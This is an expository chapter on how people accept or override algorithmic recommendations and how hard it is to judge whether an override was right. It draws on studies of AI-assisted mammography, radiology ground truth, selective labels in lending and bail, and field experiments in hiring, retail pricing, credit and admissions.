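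In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, and the hospital's image system sorted the mammograms into separate worklists. One radiologist read each mammogram with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious places, but radiologists were supposed to display the marks only after reading the image themselves. The system flagged the riskiest 1% or so, and radiologists were told to call those women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

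In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues explain that they expected the AI score itself to change how radiologists read. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, screening detected one cancer for every 14 mammograms with a score of 10, but only one for about every 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. A radiologist who knows this can examine high-scoring mammograms more closely and be slower to flag low-scoring ones.

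The cancers and readings in each group were as follows:

| | AI procedure | Standard procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, before the next screening or within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

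The AI procedure found 29% more cancers at screening, with almost the same number of false alarms. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI procedure and 1.76 with the standard one. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes this as a 12% reduction, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That range rules out an increase of more than 20%, which was the standard the researchers had set in advance for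 accepting the AI procedure as no worse.

Radiologists' readings fell by 44.2%, almost entirely because the sorting rule sent only mammograms with a score of 10 for a second reading. Reading 52,872 mammograms twice takes 105,744 readings, while reading 53,043 once and 3,800 of them again takes 56,843. Most of the remaining readings came from meetings at which two radiologists discussed difficult cases. The reduction therefore did not depend on radiologists trusting the AI enough to read faster. The trial did not measure how long they spent, so the reduction in hours could be larger or smaller than 44.2%.

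Radiologists still used their own judgment. They called back only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms the system had flagged as riskiest, so an override log would record most of the system's strongest warnings as rejected. But many of those warnings were wrong. Among the first 80,000 women, the system flagged 490. Radiologists called back 189 of them, and 136 of those had cancer. Calling back all 490 would have meant further tests for another 301 women.

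### Optional advice and a required procedure

At Urbanside, breast radiologists who dismissed the AI's marks worked much as they would have without it. Under the Swedish procedure, the AI's score determined whether a second radiologist would read the same mammogram, so the AI would have affected the work even if the first radiologist dismissed every mark. The score still had this effect when staff were too busy to look at the marks, and the procedure reduced the amount they had to read.

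The trial does not show that Urbanside's radiologists were wrong to dismiss their tool's marks. It tested one AI system at one Swedish reading center, mostly with experienced radiologists. It also compared the whole AI procedure with standard double reading, so the extra cancers could have come from better software, the scores, the marks or the new division of work. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, used AI differently in screening and found only 4% to 5% more cancers. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the software or how the hospital used it could explain the difference.

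The routine may also have kept changing during the trial. The AI procedure found 20% more cancers among the first 80,000 women but 29% more in the full trial. Radiologists may have learned to work with the scores and come to trust them, although chance could also explain the rise. Lång and colleagues warn that growing trust could eventually lead radiologists to rely on the AI too much.

A trial with a third group could separate the effect of the routine from that of the software. In that group, two radiologists would read every mammogram, as usual, with the same AI marks available. If they found as many cancers as radiologists following the AI procedure, the new routine would have saved work without improving detection. If they found fewer, the new routine would account for some of the gain in detection.

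## What happens when nobody can say whether the algorithm was right?

The Swedish researchers could judge their screening procedure because, for up to two years afterward, they counted the cancers that screening had missed. Laboratory researchers don't have to wait, because they choose tasks whose answers they already know. They can also tell participants at once how they did. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams used two AI systems to help them answer questions with known answers. The researchers could therefore calculate that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be helped, and that the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases they had initially got right.

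Many people get advice at work that they can't check against a known correct answer. Experts may disagree about the right answer, or the outcome may take years to arrive. The outcome an organization records may only roughly measure what it wants. The decision can also prevent anyone from seeing the outcome, as when a bank refuses a loan and can't learn whether the applicant would have repaid it. These problems need different remedies, and an organization can face all of them at once.

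### Experts who disagree about the answer

Managers at Urbanside, the hospital whose radiologists ignored some AI tools and used another carefully, also had to decide which new tools to adopt. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed 23 of these managers for 11 months and observed 31 of their evaluation meetings. Most of the managers also worked as radiologists. The managers chose five tools with high reported accuracy and tried each on the hospital's own cases, but none met their expectations.

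Developers usually reported accuracy as an AUC, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. It is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case with the disease than to one without it. In practice, "with the disease" means that the answer key says so, and the answer keys varied:

| Tool | Reported accuracy | Developers' answer key | Answer key in the hospital's trial |
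|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 (a similar measure) | Outlines by one of four experts, approved by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Average of two pediatric radiologists |
| Chest x-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsies within 120 days | Mostly one breast radiologist |
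| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist, with some biopsies and three-month follow-ups |

The managers first blamed the tools. "The segmentation is atrocious!" said one, looking at a tumor outline that included half the scalp. Then they examined the outline their own expert had drawn as the correct answer, and found it patchy. Neuroradiologists have several standards for outlining tumors, which give different results. The same manager decided that the expert's outline was acceptable under the usual protocol, but that the protocol itself might not be good.

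The disappointing trials therefore don't prove the tools were inaccurate. The mammogram tool's developers had checked it against biopsies, whereas the hospital mostly compared it with one radiologist's opinion. If the tool found a cancer that this radiologist had missed, the hospital would have counted the finding as a mistake.

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the managers' difficulty by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. "Know-what" is what experts can write down, such as the label "malignant". "Know-how" is the practiced skill of reaching that conclusion, which includes comparing earlier images, ordering an ultrasound and discussing a puzzling case with colleagues. Developers' labels capture only the know-what. For the mammogram tool, the developers had experts judge each case without the patient's earlier images, so that people and software had the same information. Radiologists consider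 it malpractice to skip those images in ordinary work, so the comparison underestimated what they could do.

Software can be accurate without working the way an expert does. If its answers agree with biopsies and later diagnoses, it hardly matters that it skips steps experts take, such as discussing a case with a colleague. Experts' know-how matters most when their opinions are the only standard for checking the answers, because a label then records an expert's conclusion but not how carefully the expert reached it.

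### Are experts protecting their authority?

Experts have a motive for saying that the truth is contested. If only a radiologist can recognize a good diagnosis, no outsider can show that software does better. Lebovitz and colleagues cite the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who argued that professions protect their tacit knowledge to gain legitimacy and fend off competitors, and Beth Bechky, who found that engineers kept their status partly because their drawings left out important tricks of the trade.

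The order of events at Urbanside gives the objection some support. The managers accepted experienced radiologists' opinions as ground truth until the tools' results conflicted with their own colleagues' judgments. If the results had matched, the managers might never have asked how reliable the ground truth was.

Their later actions are harder to explain as self-protection. They decided to go further with three of the five tools, including those for bone age and brain tumors, which had the least settled standards. They reasoned that where existing methods were poor, even a flawed tool might improve them. They also expressed doubts that didn't strengthen their own authority. "I have no idea how good we are", one manager said of radiologists who judge bone age. This doesn't rule out self-interest, since radiologists would still have the final say over any tool the hospital adopted.

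A better test is whether experts disagree when they have no software to compete with. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade 50 knee x-rays for arthritis without knowing the AI's answers, the existing labels or one another's grades. The three graders' agreement was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Even after meeting to settle their differences, they classed 23 of the 50 x-rays as borderline.

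Two of the three panel members were still in training, which may have increased the disagreement. But they could not have been contradicting the AI to protect their profession, because they didn't know its output. A blinded panel can show that a disagreement is genuine, even if the panel cannot resolve it.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Some questions have a definite answer that nobody can know yet. One Urbanside manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result for breast cancer was wrong. Feedback on lending decisions is similarly slow, whereas patients soon see the effect of an insulin dose.

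Without timely feedback, as *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes, people cannot verify whether advice was correct. They may then judge it by whether it agrees with them. Suppose a loan officer makes the right decision in 80% of cases and the software in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

chance of disagreement = (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.26

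An officer who trusts their own judgment will think the software is wrong in 26% of cases, although it is wrong in only 10%. The software is right in 18 of every 26 disagreements, but the officer counts all 26 against it. Two officers with the same software could form opposite opinions of it, because the one who makes more mistakes would see more disagreements.

A laboratory experiment with immediate feedback would correct this impression. A field researcher who interviewed the officer would hear a sincere complaint about inaccurate software, and might have no records to check it against. The bank could eventually check the complaint against repayment records, but by then it might have replaced the software.

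### Outcomes that stand in for the goal

Even a prompt and undisputed record may measure the wrong thing. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the outcome people care about from the proxy that software predicts. For example, developers have used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for medical need, re-arrest for reoffending, and supervisors' reviews for job performance.

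Suppose a hospital uses software to choose patients for a program of extra care, and the software predicts what each patient will cost. A nurse overrides it to enroll a very sick woman who has cost little because she lives far from a clinic and rarely sees a doctor. If her costs stay low, the hospital's records will make it look as if the software was right and the nurse was wrong. But the nurse was judging the woman's need for care, and those records can only be used to check the software's cost prediction.

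In hiring, too, it can be unclear whether an algorithm was right. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, ask whether a successful candidate is one who passes every interview, which is often treated as the correct answer for hiring software, or one who then performs well for years. Software trained on interview results could learn to predict interviewers' preferences very accurately without finding better employees.

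Experts' labels can be proxies too. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Inversion Problem* that software trained on radiologists' diagnoses predicts what radiologists say in the moment, while its developers hope to predict their considered judgment.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test to expose such problems. People in an organization imagine software that predicts the recorded outcome perfectly, then ask what would still worry them. If hospital staff would still worry about patients who need care but cost little, predicting cost more accurately will not solve the problem. Guerdan and colleagues also suggest testing predictions against several recorded outcomes. If the patients the software ranks highest also have more emergency admissions and worse test results, predicted cost is probably a reasonable guide to need. If they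 don't, the hospital needs a different measure before it can judge whether nurses' overrides are mistakes.

### Decisions that hide the outcome

In a laboratory, a participant's guess about, say, a stranger's weight has no effect on the right answer. At work, the decision often determines whether there is an outcome to observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name and uses the example of bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases them.

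Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans. The software would approve 600 of them, but the officers refuse 60 of those. The officers also approve 40 of the 400 whom the software would refuse:

| | Officers approve | Officers refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Software would approve | 540, repayment visible | 60, repayment hidden |
| Software would refuse | 40, repayment visible | 360, repayment hidden |

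The officers override the software 100 times. The bank can see whether 580 borrowers repay, but only 40 of them received their loans through an override, so it has no outcome for the other 60 overrides. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting this problem as a consultant to a company that made very small loans. Its records could show whether the software was right when it was stricter than the loan officers, but not when it was more lenient.

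Now suppose that 30 of the 40 borrowers repay. The officers were right in three quarters of the overrides that the bank can score. The bank can't know how many of the 60 applicants they refused would have repaid. The officers were right in only 30 of their 100 overrides if all 60 would have repaid, and in 90 if all 60 would have defaulted. If the bank let the software decide alone, it could therefore make anywhere from 40 fewer to 80 more mistakes per 1,000 applications.

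The 360 applicants whom both the officers and the software would refuse don't affect this comparison, because the two decisions are either both right or both wrong for each applicant. They do matter to a bank that wants to know how many good borrowers it turns away.

The bank can't assume that the 60 refused applicants would have repaid as often as the 540 whom everyone approved. The officers had some reason for singling them out, perhaps something they learned in an interview, and the bank wants to find out whether that reason was a good one.

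Ignoring refused applicants can also make software look far better than it is. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulation in which a test on previously approved borrowers suggested that about 1.4% of the applicants a scoring model accepted would default. The default rate was about 21% when the model was tested on a representative sample of new applicants. Earlier screening had already removed most of the risky people on whom the model would have made mistakes.

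Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Doctors order definitive tests such as biopsies mainly for patients who already look ill. A biopsy can show whether an AI was right to flag a suspicious spot, but few doctors would order one for a patient both they and the AI had cleared. Following all the patients for long enough can reveal some of the cancers that both missed.

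A decision can also change the outcome instead of hiding it. Suppose software warns that a student will fail, and the school provides a tutor. If the student passes, the warning will look false in the record, although the student might have failed without the tutor. If the school tutored every student the software flagged and nearly all of them passed, the software would look very inaccurate.

### What random assignment can recover

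The most direct way for the bank to learn about refused applicants is to approve some at random. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from Monedo, a lender that had done this. Using the randomly approved loans as a check, they found that estimates based only on ordinary approvals were typically off by 0.12 on the AUC scale. A method that also estimated the likely outcomes of refused applicants cut the error to 0.01.

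Approving applicants at random is expensive because some of the extra borrowers will default, and courts could hardly release dangerous defendants just to test a risk score. A cheaper check is to see how refused applicants handle their other debts. In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of consumer credit, more than 90% of applicants had at least one loan product on their credit report. Repayment of other debts is still a proxy, because someone may keep up with a small credit card bill but default on a mortgage.

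An organization can also leave every decision to its staff and randomize only whether they see the software's advice. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that comparing the two groups reveals whether the advice reduces mistakes, even though nobody can count all the mistakes in either group.

Suppose the bank randomly divides 2,000 applications into two groups of 1,000. In the group without the software's advice, officers approve 580 applicants, of whom 530 repay and 50 default. In the group with it, they approve 600, of whom 548 repay and 52 default. Nobody knows how many applicants in each group would repay if they all got loans, but random assignment makes the number, R, about the same in both. The mistakes are then:

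| | Without advice | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers refused | R − 530 | R − 548 | 18 fewer |
| Bad borrowers approved | 50 | 52 | 2 more |
| All mistakes | R − 480 | R − 496 | 16 fewer |

The unknown R disappears when the bank subtracts one column from the other. This works only if the advice affects repayment solely through the officer's decision. If officers told applicants their scores, for example, some applicants might become more careful with money.

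Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to interim data on 1,891 cases from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk tool's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. The judge could require cash bail or release the person without a deposit. The decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation therefore made the judge's decisions match it more often, but it did not significantly change the judge's error rate.

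Comparing the judge with the tool on its own was harder because the tool never made decisions in the trial. The researchers could only calculate a range for the difference, as in the loan example, but the range was narrow enough to show that the tool alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did.

Random assignment does not fix the problem of using a poor proxy for whether a decision was right. The Dane County analysis counts releasing someone as a mistake if they would then miss court or commit a new offense, depending on which outcome it uses. A judge who also cares whether jail will cause a defendant to lose a job may reasonably accept more of these "mistakes".

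### Over-reliance without an answer key

Over-reliance usually means accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Both definitions assume someone knows which advice was correct. An experiment by Baltay and colleagues shows how much can depend on that assumption. In it, 51 high school students with no medical training judged whether knee x-rays showed arthritis, with and without help from an AI the researchers chose for its imperfect accuracy.

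Scored against the labels in a public dataset, the AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Scored against the blinded panel's grades, without the borderline x-rays, it raised accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that was not significant in the main analysis. The measured rate of over-reliance, here the share of all decisions in which students agreed with the AI when it was wrong, varied even more:

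| Answer key | X-rays scored | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Public dataset | 50 | 15.6% |
| Public dataset, without the panel's borderline cases | 27 | 11.4% |
| Panel, without borderline cases | 27 | 7.8% |
| Panel, borderline cases counted as healthy | 50 | 13.9% |
| Panel, borderline cases counted as arthritis | 50 | 20.9% |

The students' decisions are the same in every row. Some of the variation comes from leaving out the hardest x-rays, but the three rows with all 50 x-rays still range from 13.9% to 20.9%. The kind of mistake also changes. If borderline knees count as healthy, most of the over-reliance on the AI was accepting false alarms, but if they count as arthritic, all of it was missed diagnoses. A teacher trying to correct the students' habits would draw opposite conclusions from the two answer keys.

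Even without knowing the right answer, researchers can measure how often people open a tool, override it or change their minds. But they would need to know a boy's true bone age to say that Dr. D at Urbanside relied too little on the AI when she kept her own estimate, and her profession has no independent way to establish it.

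## What do records of overrides in hiring, lending and retail show?

Dr. D's profession has no independent way to check a bone age, but many companies eventually learn how their decisions turned out. An employer knows how long each new worker stayed, a shop knows its profit on each product, and a lender knows who paid late. If a company also keeps the software's recommendations, researchers can study thousands of real overrides and their results.

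Comparing the products on which managers override the software with those they leave alone can mislead, because managers tend to step in when a product is already in trouble. Suppose a shop's managers override the software on 100 products and lose money on 40 of them, but lose money on only 10 of every 100 products they leave alone. The overrides may still have been good decisions, because the shop might have lost money on 60 of those 100 products without them. Researchers therefore need to estimate what would have happened in the same cases without the override.

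### Hiring against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-center work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behavior at work, and an algorithm turned the answers into a green, yellow or red score. Hiring managers had this score as well as the résumé and interview. The firms encouraged them to use it but let them hire whomever they preferred.

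The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, and people hired with it stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it. Turnover mattered to these firms because the median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first several weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. Exceptions are ambiguous, as their model of a manager's choice shows:

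manager's payoff = (1 − k) × worker's value to the firm + k × other appeal

An applicant's "other appeal" could be a shared hobby or a good interview impression unrelated to the job. A manager with a high k gives it a lot of weight, whether from bias or by mistake, and so makes many exceptions. A manager with a low k who learns a great deal from interviews also makes many exceptions, but the two types get different results. If managers made exceptions only when they knew better than the test, those who made more of them should have hired better workers.

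Managers who made more exceptions to the algorithm's hiring recommendations hired worse workers, as measured by how long they stayed. Workers stayed 6% to 7% less time when their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher. The researchers estimate that a firm whose managers all made few exceptions (the 10th percentile) would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose managers all made many (the 90th percentile).

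### Why the applicants must be similar

This comparison is fair only if the managers were choosing from similar applicants. Suppose one manager hires three people from a pool of five greens, three yellows and two reds, and picks two greens and a yellow. Hiring the yellow ahead of three unhired greens counts as three exceptions. The maximum possible was 19, if the manager had hired both reds and a yellow, so the exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. A colleague whose pool contains only one green hires that person and two yellows. This colleague's exception rate is zero because no green applicant was passed over, but a simple count of yellow hires would make the colleague look more dismissive of the test.

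The rate adjusts for the colors in the applicant pool but not for other differences between workplaces. An unpleasant location, for example, might attract poor managers and also drive workers away. Hoffman and colleagues therefore compared managers at the same location and adjusted for the number and quality of applicants and for local unemployment.

The main weakness is that the records contain hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, a manager who then hired a yellow one would appear to have ignored the test. The result held in pools with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, where this is less likely to have happened.

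Applicants who never got a job have no tenure to compare, just as refused borrowers have no repayment record, so another check used people whom a manager passed over one month and hired later. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. Greens also stayed 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that difference could be due to chance.

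Tenure also doesn't measure how well people worked, and a manager might sensibly hire someone fast who will leave soon. For about a quarter of the hires, at six of the firms, the researchers had data on output per hour, such as the number of calls handled. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a sizeable gain. Output per hour does not measure, say, whether callers were happy with the service.

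These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to discover their mistakes. The jobs also involved no teamwork. An interview might reveal more useful information about a future surgeon or head of department than about someone who will enter data alone.

### Random blocks in retail

Retailers can test overrides more directly by blocking some of them at random. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a test at a chain that sells replacement car parts. Software recommended which parts to stock in which stores, and the company's merchants could overrule it. For each part, the retailer followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and the merchants in the rest. Because this compares the same part in similar stores, a difference in profit can be attributed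 to the merchants' decisions.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it for parts in the growth stage of their life cycle, when sales are still rising, but reduced it for mature and declining parts.

Merchants' private information may explain why overrides were more useful for growth-stage parts. A part for a recent car model has a short sales history, but a merchant may know that many of those cars will soon reach the age at which the part wears out. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales history probably contains most of what the merchant knows. But the retailer could not randomize a part's life-cycle stage, so growth-stage parts may have differed in other ways that made overrides more useful.

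*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer where three of the four authors worked. An algorithm chooses a discount for each product in each country. Managers who specialize in one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace the algorithm's price only with a lower one. They did so for about 7% of daily prices.

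The company forecast the profit margin at the algorithm's price and at the manager's, and used the difference to rank the managers' interventions. The first experiment blocked only interventions from the lower half of this ranking, to limit the commercial risk, while the second could block any intervention. In both, the researchers randomized whole groups of similar products, because a shopper who finds one coat at a discount may not buy the coat next to it.

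The effects of blocking on products with an intervention were as follows:

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Products in the experiment | About 32,900 | About 650,000 |
| Countries | 12 | 8 |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Interventions blocked | Only those ranked in the lower half | All |
| Change in price | +30% | +14% |
| Change in units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Change in revenue | −60% | −38% |
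| Change in profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% gain was probably less dramatic than it sounds. When the researchers split these products by predicted quality, they found that without the block, one group would have made a profit and the other a loss. Total profit was therefore probably low to begin with, so even a modest gain could be a large percentage increase.

The 38% fall in revenue applies only to products with an intervention. Across the whole product range in the second experiment, blocking had no significant effect on revenue or profit.

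The average in the second experiment hid differences between interventions. Blocking those in the upper half of the ranking reduced profit, while blocking those in the lower half appeared to raise it, although the lower-half sample was too small to rule out chance. The profit results in the two experiments are compatible because the first excluded the interventions most likely to help.

Managers made some bad interventions because they set the same discount in every country. Suppose a coat sells badly in Italy but well at full price in Sweden. The algorithm can cut the price only in Italy, but a manager who responds to the Italian figures also gives Swedish customers a discount they didn't need. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca point to a different obstacle for pricing software such as Zara's, which is that users who don't trust the tool stick with what they did before.

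Two weeks is a short time to judge a discount. If a coat stays unsold because the company blocked a price cut, it may need a deeper cut at the end of the season, and the experiment would have missed that loss. Zalando's managers also didn't know that the company was blocking some of their prices. If it did so permanently, they would notice and might put less effort into looking for good opportunities.

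People can also take longer than two weeks to start using their discretion. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* reports a field experiment in which a pharmacy chain let local managers set prices. The managers started setting prices only after two months, and then tended to raise the prices of drugs that were already expensive.

### What a lender knows about a borrower

The private-information account also makes a prediction about lending. Overrides should help most with borrowers about whom the software has little data.

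Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, tested this on 428 companies that lend to their customers by letting them pay later for goods. All subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose model recommended a credit limit for each customer. At the end of November 2018, a random half of the companies received an on-screen slider for moving the limit up or down, with instructions to use it to add their expertise and private information.

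Late payments then fell 13% more among lenders with the slider than among those without it. The improvement came from privately held borrowers that had no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference to late payments by publicly listed companies, or by private ones with an account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The model may already have been using most of the available information about those borrowers.

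Payment got worse among borrowers with many competing lenders. But lenders with the slider also received a larger increase in orders, so some may have knowingly accepted more risk to win business. The model was built to predict late payment. If researchers checked only the payments, an override that increased sales but led to a few late payments would look like a mistake.

Lenders without the slider could already depart from the recommended limit to varying degrees, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. Credit2B did not save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the amounts lent. They had only two months of later outcomes and had not registered in advance which groups of borrowers they would compare. Lenders with the slider also received an email and the offer of a webinar about using private information, which may have made them think harder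 about their customers, much as expecting a score made the Colombian loan committees more ready to decide.

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on a record of what lenders knew at a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company relied on loan officers until 2020 and on AI alone from 2021 to mid-2023. It then brought officers back because regulators had capped its interest rates, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the risk, and because it wanted to attract a broader set of small businesses.

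The AI recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application, makes the final decision and writes down the reasons. The company assigns applications to officers at random.

The study covers 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers lent 161,846 yuan at 14.5%, whereas the AI had recommended 126,947 yuan at 18.2%. The AI had recommended refusing about 61% of the loans. The officers' loans earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan under the AI's recommendations. In about 43% of cases, the officer's changes reduced the estimated profit.

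The figure for the AI is a calculation, because the company never made the loans the AI recommended. Suppose the AI recommends lending 100,000 yuan for a year at 16%, and the officer lends 130,000 at 14%. The officer's loan brings in 18,200 yuan of interest instead of 16,000. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower is equally likely to default in either case, so they count the officer's loan as more profitable. If larger loans are harder to repay, the AI's smaller loan would have been safer than the calculation implies. Most of the difference in profit came from the size of the loans, so the officers' higher average profit is weak evidence that their judgment was better than the AI's.

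How their contribution varied between loans is more informative. The table gives the difference in the officer's estimated contribution to profit, as a percentage of the amount lent:

| Feature of the loan or decision | Difference |
|---|---|
| Officer noted that the family would support the borrower | +0.5 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or an oddity in the cash flow | +0.4 |
| Officer's notes were among the longest quarter | +0.4 |
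| Decision made in the busiest hours of the day | −0.2 |
| Decision made on working days around a national holiday | −0.4 |
| Officer asked for documents that the AI had already processed | −0.5 |
| Officer was behind colleagues in the number of loans approved | −0.7 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same hometown | −1.0 |
| Borrower also had loans elsewhere | −1.5 |

Officers did better when they had learned something the AI was unlikely to know. One wrote that a borrower's two daughters had little debt and were willing to support the business. Officers contributed less when they had a target to meet, had a personal tie to the borrower or were probably tired. Favoritism apparently outweighed any useful private knowledge an officer gained from sharing a hometown with the borrower.

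Chen and colleagues interpret the results for borrowers with other loans and for requests for documents as signs of algorithm aversion, but both results have simpler explanations. Other debts make a case harder to judge, and an officer might ask to see a business permit because something in the meeting seemed suspicious. Neither result shows that officers valued the advice less because it came from an algorithm.

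On July 1, 2024, the company began evaluating officers on the default rate of their loans as well as the number they approved. Afterwards, notes about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains than before, and hometown ties did less damage. But decisions made at busy times or around holidays became more costly, as did those that Chen and colleagues attribute to algorithm aversion. The new evaluation may not explain all of these changes, because the company kept no comparison group under the old rules and separated its lending and sales departments around the same time.

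### Useful overrides without private information

People can improve on software's decisions even when they have no extra information. Huelden and colleagues think this explains many of the good interventions at Zalando. The company limits how far the algorithm can change a price from one week to the next, in case its forecasts are wrong. Suppose a 50% discount on a jacket is best according to the forecasts, but the limit allows only 20% this week. A manager who sets 50% improves the price by doing what the software would have done without the limit. This would also explain how the company could use its own forecasts to identify good overrides, which would be hard if the overrides' value came only from information missing from the data.

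If so, Zalando could get some of the same benefit by relaxing the limit when a forecast is reliable. But the managers follow fashion trends that are hard to put into data, and the experiments could not separate the two sources of value.

In lending, people can also notice when a recommendation doesn't make sense. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people evaluated loan applications together with an algorithm. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those made by either people or the algorithm alone.

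Useful disagreement often began when the algorithm's recommendation seemed to conflict with the factors it listed as most important. For example, it might recommend refusing a loan but list a steady income and years of punctual repayment among those factors. An evaluator can see that something is wrong without knowing anything else about the applicant. General differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not better decisions.

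In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu explains that the researchers varied whether loan officers could see the algorithm's reasons. Seeing them made the officers' overrides more accurate but not much more frequent, although the article introduces the experiment as one that encouraged officers to question the AI. The gains came from a small number of corrections, mainly for good applicants whom the lender would otherwise have refused, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. A bank that told its staff to challenge the software more often could therefore lose the benefit.

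At Tapestry, by contrast, employees who understood a simple model convinced themselves to overrule it. The results may differ because Tapestry's employees could follow the whole calculation, while the loan evaluators saw the reasons for a single recommendation. No experiment has compared the two kinds of explanation on the same task.

A person's final say can be valuable even when it does not improve the advice. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. An AI produced advice on these investments, and bankers could change it before it went to customers. The bankers changed the advice significantly, but its average quality stayed about the same.

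The researchers then invited customers at a branch to invest money provided for the experiment. After making a first choice, each customer received advice labeled as coming from an AI, from a banker working with an AI, or from a banker. The last two groups got the same advice under different labels. Customers followed the banker and AI together more closely than the AI alone, especially for riskier investments, and earned more as a result. They followed the advice about as closely when the label mentioned only the banker, so the reason apparently wasn't a belief that people and AI do better together. A follow-up online experiment suggested that the reason was emotional trust in the human advisor.

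If the bank had looked only at the quality of the advice, it would have concluded that the bankers added nothing. But customers gained only because the advice was good, and a banker's involvement could also make bad advice more persuasive.

### Two equally good models

Records can also make people seem to rely on a score when they don't. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in admissions at a selective US university, where, as in hiring, officers choose a few people from many applicants. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well, one trained on a single year of past applications and the other on two. Each model scored all 19,545 applicants from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of them. For each application, admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random.

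When the models disagreed about an applicant, showing officers the higher score instead of the lower one raised the probability of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Applicants with higher displayed scores were still much more likely to be admitted, because officers and models mostly favored the same applicants independently. In an ordinary record, that pattern would look like evidence that officers followed the scores.

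The experiment does not rule out a modest influence. About 4% of the applicants whose scores differed got in, and the data are compatible with the higher score raising that figure by about one percentage point, a relative increase of a quarter. Every application came with a score, so the researchers could not tell how officers would have decided without one.

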